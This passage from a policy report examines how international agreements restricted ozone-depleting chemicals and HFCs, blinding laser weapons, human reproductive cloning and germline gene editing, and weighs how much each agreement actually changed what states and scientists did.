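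The same weakness affects the CFCs that factories may legally make as raw material. Bourguet and Lickley estimate that poorer countries made 57 percent of the CFC-113 and CFC-114 produced for this purpose in 2015–2019, yet only richer countries had reported making any CFC-113 in those years. Some of this production may legally have gone unreported, because a plant that makes a CFC and uses it up in one continuous process does not have to report it.

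### Climate harm and the Kigali Amendment

The substitutes were also harmful. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, so members added them to the list in 1992. HFCs do not, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. CFCs warm it even more, so the switch still reduced warming, and Rabe estimates the harm from HFCs at about a tenth of the protocol's climate benefits. But demand for air conditioning grew quickly, and HFC emissions rose sharply in the 2000s. The protocol had directed research towards molecules that spared the ozone layer, and in 1987 their effect on the climate was a secondary concern.

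In Kigali in 2016, the protocol's members agreed to restrict HFCs, which warm the climate but do not damage ozone. Richer countries must cut production and use by 85 percent by the mid-2030s, and poorer countries have until the 2040s. Full compliance would avoid about 0.4°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

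The Kigali Amendment is not the only reason HFC use has fallen. Denmark began taxing HFCs around 2000, and the European Union was already phasing them down before the Kigali meeting. The EU's use fell by more than 40 percent between 2015 and 2023. The amendment required little of Europe that was not already under way, which is another instance of the selection problem. It probably had more effect in poorer countries, where few such laws existed and the Multilateral Fund pays for much of the change. Production and consumption there began to fall in 2023.

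Funding is now the protocol's main weakness. During the negotiations, allAfrica reported that the protocol's technical panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members approved $695 million, a little over half of the lower estimate. Congress has halted contributions from the United States, which used to provide about a quarter of the fund's income. Rabe also expected the EPA to delay American HFC limits in 2026.

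When Rabe wrote in April 2026, the United States had not left the amendment, and the 2020 law that sets the country's HFC limits, which President Trump signed in his first term, was still in force. Most of the American cooling industry wants to keep both. Its firms have invested in the next generation of coolants, and they could lose access to foreign markets under the treaty's trade rules, first written in 1987, if the country fell out of compliance.

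## Banning a weapon before armies field it: blinding lasers

Unlike CFCs, lasers for blinding soldiers had barely gone on sale when states banned their use. In spring 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco showed one at an arms fair in the Philippines. On 13 October governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

Lasers are unusually dangerous to eyes because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a small point on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. A beam that would do little to a soldier's skin can therefore destroy part of his sight, and no treatment restores it. By 1995 armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they did not intend to give them up.

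### What the protocol prohibits

The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add rules on particular weapons. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if it has other combat functions. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

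The wording about combat functions settled a disagreement over which weapons the ban would cover. The American delegation had proposed "specifically designed" and said that this covered a weapon for which blinding was only one purpose. France understood it to mean designed exclusively for blinding, and Britain preferred "primarily". Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* how the ICRC urged delegates to write the American reading into the text. Without that wording, an army could have exempted a blinding weapon by giving it a second use.

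Article 3 makes a wide exception for blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military uses of lasers, including use against optical equipment. Article 2 requires states to take feasible precautions against blinding people, such as training their troops. Britain and the United States wanted this duty to fall on states because they feared that soldiers might face war-crimes charges for accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder. Most delegations would have accepted a general ban on blinding with lasers as a method of warfare, but the final text doesn't contain one.

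The exception for optical equipment is the hardest to interpret. A laser that burns out a camera may injure a bystander by accident, but one aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. That is a natural reading of "incidental", but Article 1 weakens her case because it covers only unenhanced vision, which excludes an eye behind binoculars. A weapon designed only to blind people through their gunsights may therefore fall outside the ban.

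Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. A party may therefore study, test, build and store a blinding laser without breaking the protocol. The conference's final declaration recognised the need for a "total prohibition", but the declaration isn't binding.

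Delegates also disagreed about how to define blindness. An eye specialist told them that lasers destroy patches of the retina, so a test of how sharply someone sees would measure the wrong thing. Several delegations still insisted on a number, and the protocol uses 20/200, meaning that a person sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. One delegation said the figure mattered to its weapons designers, which suggests that it expected them to keep designing weapons close to the limit.

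The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties. The United States did not ratify it until January 2009, although President Clinton had promised to abide by it.

### The weapons that existed in 1995

In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public. The military described them all as ways to disrupt binoculars, gunsights and sensors, but apparently they could all blind people too. A second report, its *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any. At least five existed as prototypes. The army had sent two of these, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them.

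The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which clipped onto an M-16 rifle, was the laser weapon closest to production. The US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The army planned to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each. On 31 August 1995 it awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for the first 50, plus 25 low-power versions for training.

Norinco's ZM-87 was more powerful and heavier, weighing about 33 kilograms with its tripod. Its sales leaflet advertised the ability "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Its specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and up to ten for temporary blindness.

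Doswald-Beck writes that the ban on blinding lasers was the first since 1868, when states outlawed small exploding bullets, to prohibit a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield. That is slightly overstated, since British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. But as far as Human Rights Watch could tell, no army had fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers.

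The Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme on 5 October 1995, five weeks after the contract, and announced the decision on 12 October, the day before the Vienna conference adopted the protocol. The army had spent $23 million on the weapon and had planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. Another reason, he said, was that the defence secretary, William Perry, wanted the United States to lead by renouncing such weapons, in the hope of stopping their spread.

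The weapon's faults, such as the weight of its backpack, may explain why nobody in the Pentagon fought hard to keep it. They don't explain why the weapon ended when it did, because they had not changed in the five weeks since 31 August, while the policy and the negotiations had. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* quotes John Gresham, who attributes the weapon's end to the public stigma attached to lasers.

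By 1998 the Pentagon had cancelled several other blinding programmes, according to Human Rights Watch (1998). Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market soon after the conference. The company had built 22, and The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that several were apparently sold abroad.

### From a Swedish proposal to a treaty

Sweden and Switzerland first asked for a ban in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. A few interested states opposed it, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

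The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to examine the technology, its effects on the eye, how often soldiers suffer various injuries, and whether the law already prohibited deliberate blinding. It held the third meeting because opponents of a ban said that it was better to be blind than dead and that blindness was no worse than other wounds. The experts disagreed about existing law, but the great majority favoured a new protocol.

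In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 convention, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the mandate allowed new subjects, which created an opportunity to ban blinding lasers. In August 1994 twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke on lasers supported a ban, and by January 1995 twenty-five countries did. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the trouble a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The conference was likely to work by consensus, so one determined opponent could have blocked the protocol.

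That spring, the ZM-87 and the planned production of LCMS helped the campaign by convincing ministries that the weapons were real and would spread. The Human Rights Watch report also helped, by giving members of Congress something specific to object to. Senator Patrick Leahy and two members of the House had already written to the administration, and on 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter. The Pentagon reviewed its programmes, and on 1 September Perry announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. The conference opened on 25 September and spent only four half-day sessions on the subject. China, which had not said whether it would support a protocol, agreed to negotiate.

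Perry's wording left room for the army's existing systems, as Human Rights Watch complained at the time. The contract signed the day before suggests that the army thought LCMS was safe from cancellation. Its cancellation a month later therefore went further than the policy or the treaty required.

### Why states gave the weapon up

The campaign relied heavily on revulsion. The cover of the ICRC's brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and Inter Press Service reported a military psychologist's finding that soldiers especially fear blindness. But revulsion doesn't explain why governments ignored Sweden for eight years. Revulsion at blinding is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the law of war. An article in Just Security points out that the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but permits one designed to kill him. The ICRC answers that sudden blindness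 causes exceptionally severe disability. Human Rights Watch adds that the choice was seldom between blinding and killing, because a blinded soldier would be an easy target for ordinary weapons.

Low military value explains more. Perry found little support among senior officers, and a Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. A soldier firing a laser couldn't easily see whether he had hit anything or how far he had missed. After decades of research, the army still had no settled tactics for the weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and had reason to play down the weapon's usefulness, but the military itself admitted most of this. There was some demand, though. The Marine Corps ranked a laser of this kind fourteenth among 29 pieces of equipment it needed for close combat.

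Armies also had better ways to do the same job. Long-range guided weapons could destroy a tank without first blinding its gunner, and a rifle cost much less than an $85,000 laser attachment. So major armies could give up the laser without leaving a gap in their plans. Poorer armies and armed groups had fewer guided weapons, which is one reason rich armies worried about lasers spreading to them.

That worry gave the United States a reason to want a treaty, not merely to accept one. American troops used binoculars and laser designators more than most of their likely enemies did, and the Marine Corps warned that troops risked permanent blindness whenever they used this equipment against an opponent with lasers. Goggles block only the wavelengths their makers expect. Medical experts estimated in 1990 that a quarter to a half of unprotected soldiers in a battle with lasers would lose some vision.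 According to an American intelligence report of July 1996, Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers, so the Pentagon could not count on having the best ones.

The same fear had previously encouraged the weapon, because the Marines' answer to enemy lasers was to buy their own. The difference in 1995 was that a treaty looked achievable. At a 2022 webinar hosted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Matheson said the protocol's narrow scope had helped persuade reluctant states, since it covered only permanent and serious blindness of unenhanced vision.

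This is partly another case of the selection problem, since the protocol asked states to give up something most of them barely wanted. It differs from Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, though, because the American decision came during the negotiations and reversed a position that the government had defended eight months earlier. Without the conference and the campaign, the army would probably have taken delivery of its first 50 lasers and perhaps bought more. The army might still have abandoned LCMS within a few years because of its cost and weight.

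### Dazzlers and drone-killers

The engineers applied many of their skills to dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily with glare. In 1998 Human Rights Watch described an "explosion" of American dazzler programmes and named nine laser weapon projects that worried it. Some of these were reworked versions of older blinding weapons, including TLOS, a successor to LCMS. Drollette (2014) notes that the treaty banned the weapon but not laser research, which continued under other headings. American troops in Iraq later used green dazzlers to stop drivers who approached checkpoints too fast.

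Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends largely on distance. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a shorter one. Some newer dazzlers reduce their power when they detect a person too close, the kind of precaution Article 2 calls for. An army could remove that safeguard far more easily than it could develop a blinding laser from scratch.

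More powerful lasers now destroy objects. By March 2026, some militaries had already deployed lasers against drones, according to Chapple's *Magic Bullet?*. Britain awarded a £316 million contract in November 2025 to put its DragonFire laser on warships, and Norinco now markets a 50-kilowatt laser, according to Janes. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that the American military mistakenly shot down a US border agency's drone with a laser in February 2026. These weapons can also injure eyes, especially through reflections, but Article 3 exempts such injuries from the ban if they are incidental. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) urged states to explain what precautions they take with dazzlers and high-energy lasers, and to discuss the protocol again. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch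 suggested at the 2022 webinar that fear of reopening the negotiations had made that discussion difficult.

### Has anyone resumed work on blinding?

Reports of lasers aimed at people have continued, but few identify the weapon. In April 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship near the coast of Washington state. According to The National Interest, the source was believed to be a ZM-87, but nobody confirmed that the ship carried a laser. In March 2003 North Korean forces aimed a laser at two American helicopters. UPI's *N. Korea fired laser at troops* (2003) cited an anonymous official who described "blinding laser weapons" with the characteristics of a Chinese laser gun. If that is right, North Korea may have obtained one of the exported ZM-87s.

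Most of the more recent incidents are consistent with dazzlers or smaller devices. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew, and China said its crew had used a speed detector and a laser pointer. Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at its pilots in November 2025. Civilians also often aim laser pointers at aircraft, so a laser flash in a cockpit is poor evidence of a military programme. Pilots in the United States had reported 4,470 laser strikes in 2026 by mid-September, according to Washenko (2026), in *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*.

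China's laser rifles are the best candidates for a resumed blinding-laser programme. RSIS (2018), a Singapore research school, lists five models, two of which have the English label "blinding laser weapon". Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* treats them as a breach, and quotes the analyst Rick Fisher, who suspects China may be trying to sell them abroad. The label doesn't show whether the blindness is meant to be permanent. Even if it is, the protocol bans only using or transferring the rifles, so China may lawfully make and keep them.

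No government is publicly known to have resumed a programme to blind people permanently, but the protocol gives no one the right to inspect, and a state could run such a programme legally. The lack of known victims is better evidence that the ban on use has held. Retinal burns are distinctive, and doctors would notice large numbers of them. There is no confirmed account of an army systematically blinding soldiers with lasers, even in the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used a very wide range of other weapons.

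That record is good, and the protocol deserves some of the credit, most clearly for LCMS, which the army had just begun to buy. The protocol also led armies to avoid stating blinding as a purpose, whereas until the mid-1990s the US Air Force openly funded research on destroying eyes with lasers. It did not slow laser research in general, and dazzlers and rangefinders have kept the relevant skills in use. Human Rights Watch has since presented the ban as a model for autonomous weapons in *Precedent for Preemption*, but Crootof (2015) rejects the comparison in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. In November 2026, members of the same convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on those weapons because the United States and Russia objected, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

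## Outlawing a medical use: human reproductive cloning

States banned blinding lasers after engineers had built them, but they first made agreements against human cloning, in 1997 and 1998, when nobody knew how to clone a person. Almost thirty years later there is still no verified cloned child, though the agreements are probably only a small part of the reason.

### Nuclear transfer and its two uses

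Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell. Using a method called nuclear transfer, scientists removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from one sheep's unfertilised egg, then fused the egg with a body cell from the sheep they wanted to copy. A pulse of electricity started the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The team failed about 250 times before this worked, according to *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020).

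An embryo made this way has two possible uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a woman's womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, which diplomats usually call therapeutic cloning, scientists keep it in a dish for five or six days and then remove its inner cells, which destroys it. Those cells can grow into a line of embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Because the stem cells would carry the patient's DNA, doctors hoped the patient's immune system would not reject tissue grown from them.

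Research cloning and reproductive cloning use the same laboratory steps until the embryo is a few days old, so a team that learns to make good cloned embryos for research has also solved part of the problem of reproductive cloning.

### The agreements after Dolly

News of Dolly broke in February 1997. Governments reacted within days, and on 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In November UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome. It names reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. The declaration is not binding, and another article protects freedom of research.

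The only treaty devoted to cloning is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). It bans any attempt to create a human being who shares another's "nuclear gene set". The definition leaves out the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus because a clone gets it from the egg donor. A looser wording might have let a cloner argue that the copy was not identical.

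By November 2025, 24 states had ratified the protocol and nine had signed without ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan had not signed. Some of these countries have strict laws of their own. Britain, for example, passed a criminal ban in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that its existing law did not cover cloned embryos.

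The protocol has little to do with research. When signing, the Dutch government declared that it took "human being" to mean someone already born, a reading that leaves embryos in a dish outside the ban. The parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention, forbids creating human embryos for research, which is one reason Britain joined neither.

### Why there is no UN treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. No government defended the practice, but governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban research cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and many other states wanted to ban both. They argued that a narrower treaty would amount to tacit approval of making human embryos in order to destroy them. They also thought that once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop someone from implanting one in a womb. Britain and its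 allies wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow research cloning.

In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a cloning treaty. A year later it dropped the treaty in favor of a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on member states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life.

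The United Nations (2005) summary of the speeches shows that delegates read that clause differently. Britain, India and the Netherlands feared that others would take it as a total ban, and voted against the declaration. South Africa abstained. Its delegate thought the ambiguity was deliberate, and said the declaration allowed research cloning because such cloning aimed to protect human life. Norway had outlawed both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus.

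The British delegate complained of the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit cloning research, and Costa Rica's delegate complained of a small group that rejected any mention of human life. Both sides evidently preferred no treaty to the other side's, even though they agreed that cloning babies should be banned.

China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which all had ambitions in stem-cell research, joined Britain in voting no. Several delegates added that the declaration would not change their policies. The Bush administration claimed the vote as a victory, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But Congress has never passed a federal ban on either kind of cloning, and scientists in the United States were the first to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos.

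### From a fraud to real cloned embryos

In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean veterinary scientist, reported in the journal *Science* that he had cloned human embryos and made stem cells from them, including 11 lines that matched particular patients. His university investigated and found that he had never cloned a human embryo. The investigators also believed he had used more than 1,000 eggs for the second paper, not the 185 he reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*.

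The fraud also set back a rival, the American company Advanced Cell Technology, which lost its supply of human eggs in 2004 because the clinic that provided them thought Hwang had already succeeded. Robert Lanza, its medical director, said the company had been one round of eggs away from making stem cells. That was probably optimistic, since nobody managed it for another nine years.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon finally made stem cells from cloned human embryos, a result published in *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2013). The group had practised on monkeys, using more than 15,000 eggs, and made monkey stem cells in 2007. With very good human eggs, it could make a stem-cell line from as few as two. Adding caffeine to the liquid in which the embryos grew was one of the changes that helped. Other laboratories soon repeated the work, but as far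 as Greely could tell in 2020, none of them had tried to start a pregnancy.

### The record in monkeys

Mitalipov's cloned monkey embryos never led to a birth. The first primates cloned from body cells were two long-tailed macaques, born in Shanghai on 27 November and 5 December 2017, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Macaque Monkey Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2019). The team treated the eggs with two substances that help them reset the body cell's DNA, according to BioWorld. The same institute reported five more cloned macaques in Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*. It then turned to rhesus monkeys, which medical researchers use more widely, in Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*.

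| Source | Animal and method | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWorld | Long-tailed macaque, cells from a fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Long-tailed macaque, cells from a young monkey | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Liao and colleagues | Rhesus monkey, same method | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1, which died within a day |
| Liao and colleagues | Rhesus monkey, new method | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

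In the two long-tailed macaque experiments combined, each birth took an average of about 58 embryos and 12 surrogates, and two-thirds of the pregnancies failed. Women might do better or worse than macaques, but no ethics committee would approve a trial with similar odds. The first team also tried cells from adult monkeys, because most people who wanted a clone would have to use adult cells. Of 42 surrogates, 22 became pregnant, but only two babies were born, and both soon died.

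Liao and colleagues looked for the reason in the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. A fertilised egg erases and rewrites these marks in an orderly way. A cloned embryo does this badly, keeping some of the body cell's pattern. Certain genes that should be active only in the copy from one parent are then active in both copies. The placentas of the cloned monkeys were overgrown and calcified, and most of the rhesus fetuses died around day 40 of pregnancy.

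The new method gives the clone a placenta from an ordinary fertilised embryo. The scientists put the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the animal, inside the ordinary embryo's outer shell, which forms the placenta. The resulting male was healthy after more than two years. This is only one success, and in people each attempt would use up a fertilised embryo.

Cloning work on other primates continues for research. *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* describes a method for marmosets in which 14.5 percent of embryos cloned from skin-type cells reached the stage that yields stem cells.

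### Why there is no verified cloned child

The difficulty of the procedure is enough to explain the absence of human reproductive cloning until 2013. The agreements of 1997 to 2005 prohibited something that the best laboratories in the world could not do, so they could not have delayed it by much.

Several people nevertheless said they would clone a human. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, founded a company named Clonaid and opened a laboratory in West Virginia. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped work there, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. This was a small case of displacement, and no international agreement barred the move. In December 2002 the company announced the birth of a cloned girl, and by 2004 it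 claimed 14 children. It refused independent tests, and hardly anyone believed it.

Greely, a law professor at Stanford, is puzzled that nobody announced a plan to clone a baby once the goal was in reach, after scientists cloned human embryos in 2013 and reported the first monkeys cloned from body cells in 2018. Most of the national bans came before the announcements of the early 2000s, so they had not deterred people from making them. Many countries have never banned human cloning. He considers several explanations, including loss of public interest, and settles on none.

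The danger to mothers and infants explains much of it. Cloned cattle, sheep, goats and mice are often born too large and sickly, and a very large fetus can endanger its mother. Alan Colman, whose company helped create Dolly, thought that scientists exaggerated the danger because they abhorred human cloning. In Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*, he cites groups in which 95 to 100 percent of the cloned pigs, cows and sheep that reached birth were thriving. His figures are a fair correction about newborns, but they leave out the pregnancies that failed earlier, which are most of them.

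Danger did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 helped to produce babies from embryos whose genes he had edited. But he could use ordinary fertilised embryos, a few willing couples and standard fertility treatment. To clone a child, he would have needed hundreds of donated eggs, perhaps a dozen surrogates and a skill that very few people have, all of which would be hard to assemble in secret. The people with that skill work in well-known institutes that depend on public money and a good reputation. Mu-ming Poo, who directed the Shanghai institute, said in 2018 that his team had no intention of cloning humans.

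Demand for human clones is also weak. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely says he sees no good reason to make them, since a clone would be a different person with the same genes, like an identical twin. Infertile couples have other ways to have a child. Some rich people will pay to clone a pet, which a South Korean scientist was offering for $100,000 in 2016, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way*, but few seem to want a clone of themselves badly enough to pay for the research. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *20 years after Dolly the sheep, human cloning is no closer* (2017), Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, said nobody had applied to the American regulator to begin such work.

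Law and stigma are hard to separate. A norm against cloned babies clearly exists, because even the states that fought over research cloning agreed on it. The norm probably keeps capable scientists from trying, and national laws enforce it. But Clinton and other leaders had expressed it months before UNESCO's declaration, so the declarations mostly recorded a norm that governments already shared. The selection problem also appears here, more clearly than with the laser protocol, where the negotiations at least changed American policy.

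Nobody can rule out that someone has secretly cloned a person, because a cloned child would look like any other and only a DNA comparison with the person copied would reveal it. Still, those who have claimed success so far have wanted publicity.

### Did research cloning slow down?

Research cloning did decline, and the main reason seems to be that scientists found a substitute. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. The next year his group and James Thomson's in the United States did the same with human cells. The resulting cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells or reprogrammed cells, carry the patient's own DNA, as cells from cloned embryos do, but making them requires no eggs or embryos.

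Objections to embryo research helped bring about the substitute. *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* attributes the search for alternatives to ethical concerns and the scarcity of human eggs. Yamanaka told The New York Times in 2007 that seeing an embryo under a microscope had made him think of his daughters. He also told Scientific American that Dolly had motivated him, so cloning research led to the work that replaced it. This resembles the search for CFC substitutes, except that no treaty prompted it.

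Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, is the clearest case of someone changing course. Britain licensed him in 2005 to clone human embryos. Although the law still permitted the work, he told The Daily Telegraph in November 2007 that he would not use the licence because he thought reprogramming had more potential.

Reprogrammed cells were not a perfect replacement. Azvolinsky reports in The Scientist's *Not All Stem Cells Created Equal* that stem cells from cloned embryos seemed closer to natural embryonic cells, though a New York team found similar numbers of defects in both in 2014. Either way, most laboratories preferred reprogramming, which needed no eggs. A Korean group was still making stem cells by nuclear transfer in 2020, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*. The word "cloned" has since been applied to reprogrammed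 cells too. In July 2026 the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, explains that he only had reprogrammed stem cells.

Publication counts point the same way. *Human embryonic and induced pluripotent stem cell research trends* covers about 3,400 papers from 2008 to 2013. Research on both embryonic and induced pluripotent (reprogrammed) cells grew, but among papers that used both, a declining proportion treated embryonic cells as the "gold standard". In 2014–2016, work on reprogrammed cells alone overtook work on embryonic cells, according to *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*. Most embryonic stem cells come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, so these counts are only weak direct evidence about cloning.

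Evidence is mixed on whether restrictions slowed the neighbouring field of embryonic stem cell research. An earlier study found that American output slowed or fell between 2008 and 2010 and attributed this to President Bush's limits on federal funding. *Scope and impact of international research in human pluripotent stem cells* (2012) examined more than 1,700 papers from 2007 to 2011 and did not find the decline. Private and state money may have made up for the federal limits.

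Permissive countries did not pull ahead in research cloning, which suggests that law was not the main obstacle. Britain began licensing it in 2004, and a team in Newcastle cloned an embryo the following year but got no stem cells from it. South Korea supported Hwang lavishly, but his results were fraudulent. Japan outlawed reproductive cloning in 2000, allowed embryo research under restrictions and later funded work on Yamanaka's cells, as *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* recounts. The first real success came in the United States, where scientists could not use federal money for the work.

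Germany and Norway ban both kinds of cloning, which presumably kept scientists there from trying. That had little effect on progress worldwide, because the leading groups were elsewhere. The supply of eggs probably mattered more. Arnold Kriegstein, a stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times in 2006 that the main obstacles were the shortage of eggs and the ban on federal funding. Mitalipov's group could pay its donors several thousand dollars each, while California and Massachusetts forbade such payments for research.

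## Restricting changes that pass to children: germline editing

Editing a human embryo's genes is much easier than cloning a person, and one scientist has already produced children from edited embryos. The rules against embryo editing are therefore a better test of whether a shared prohibition can hold back a usable medical technology.

### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a person who develops from them carries the change and can pass it on to children. Doctors already edit other cells in patients, whose children do not inherit those changes. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first CRISPR treatment that edits such cells, for sickle-cell disease.

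Scientists can also edit an embryo in a dish, study it for a few days and destroy it, so no child inherits the change. Most of the rules depend on whether the editing leads to a child. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reserves the term "heritable genome editing" for work that transfers the embryo to a womb.

The main tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen point in the DNA, where it cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, sometimes by copying a correct sequence that scientists supply. The enzyme may cut in the wrong place, and the cell may repair the cut badly or lose a whole chromosome. Newly fertilised human eggs are especially poor at this repair. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) calls the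 resulting damage a significant barrier to medical use. A later method, base editing, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands.

Even an accurate tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, a fault called mosaicism. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they may not detect an error. In a hypothetical embryo where 10 of 100 cells carry a harmful error, a clinic testing five cells at random would miss it 58 percent of the time. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell before a pregnancy.

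### The Oviedo Convention and national rules

The only treaty that explicitly bans heritable editing is the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. States began signing it in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, and it took effect in December 1999. Article 13 allows interventions on the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. Article 15 leaves research free, subject to the convention's other protections. Advocates of editing have suggested that the text, which is fifteen years older than CRISPR, is out of date, but a long re-examination of Article 13 concluded that the article was not, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022).

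According to the Council of Europe, 31 states had ratified the convention by November 2025, and six, including Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, had signed without ratifying. Germany, Britain, Russia, Japan, Canada and the United States had never signed. China, which had no part in drafting it, hadn't joined either. So the treaty doesn't bind China, the United States or Britain, the three countries whose scientists have led research on embryo editing.

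States outside the Oviedo Convention often have strict rules. Germany made germline changes a crime in 1990, seven years before the convention, and stayed out partly because German critics thought it too lax about research on people who can't consent. As with cloning, some governments had banned the practice before the treaty did.

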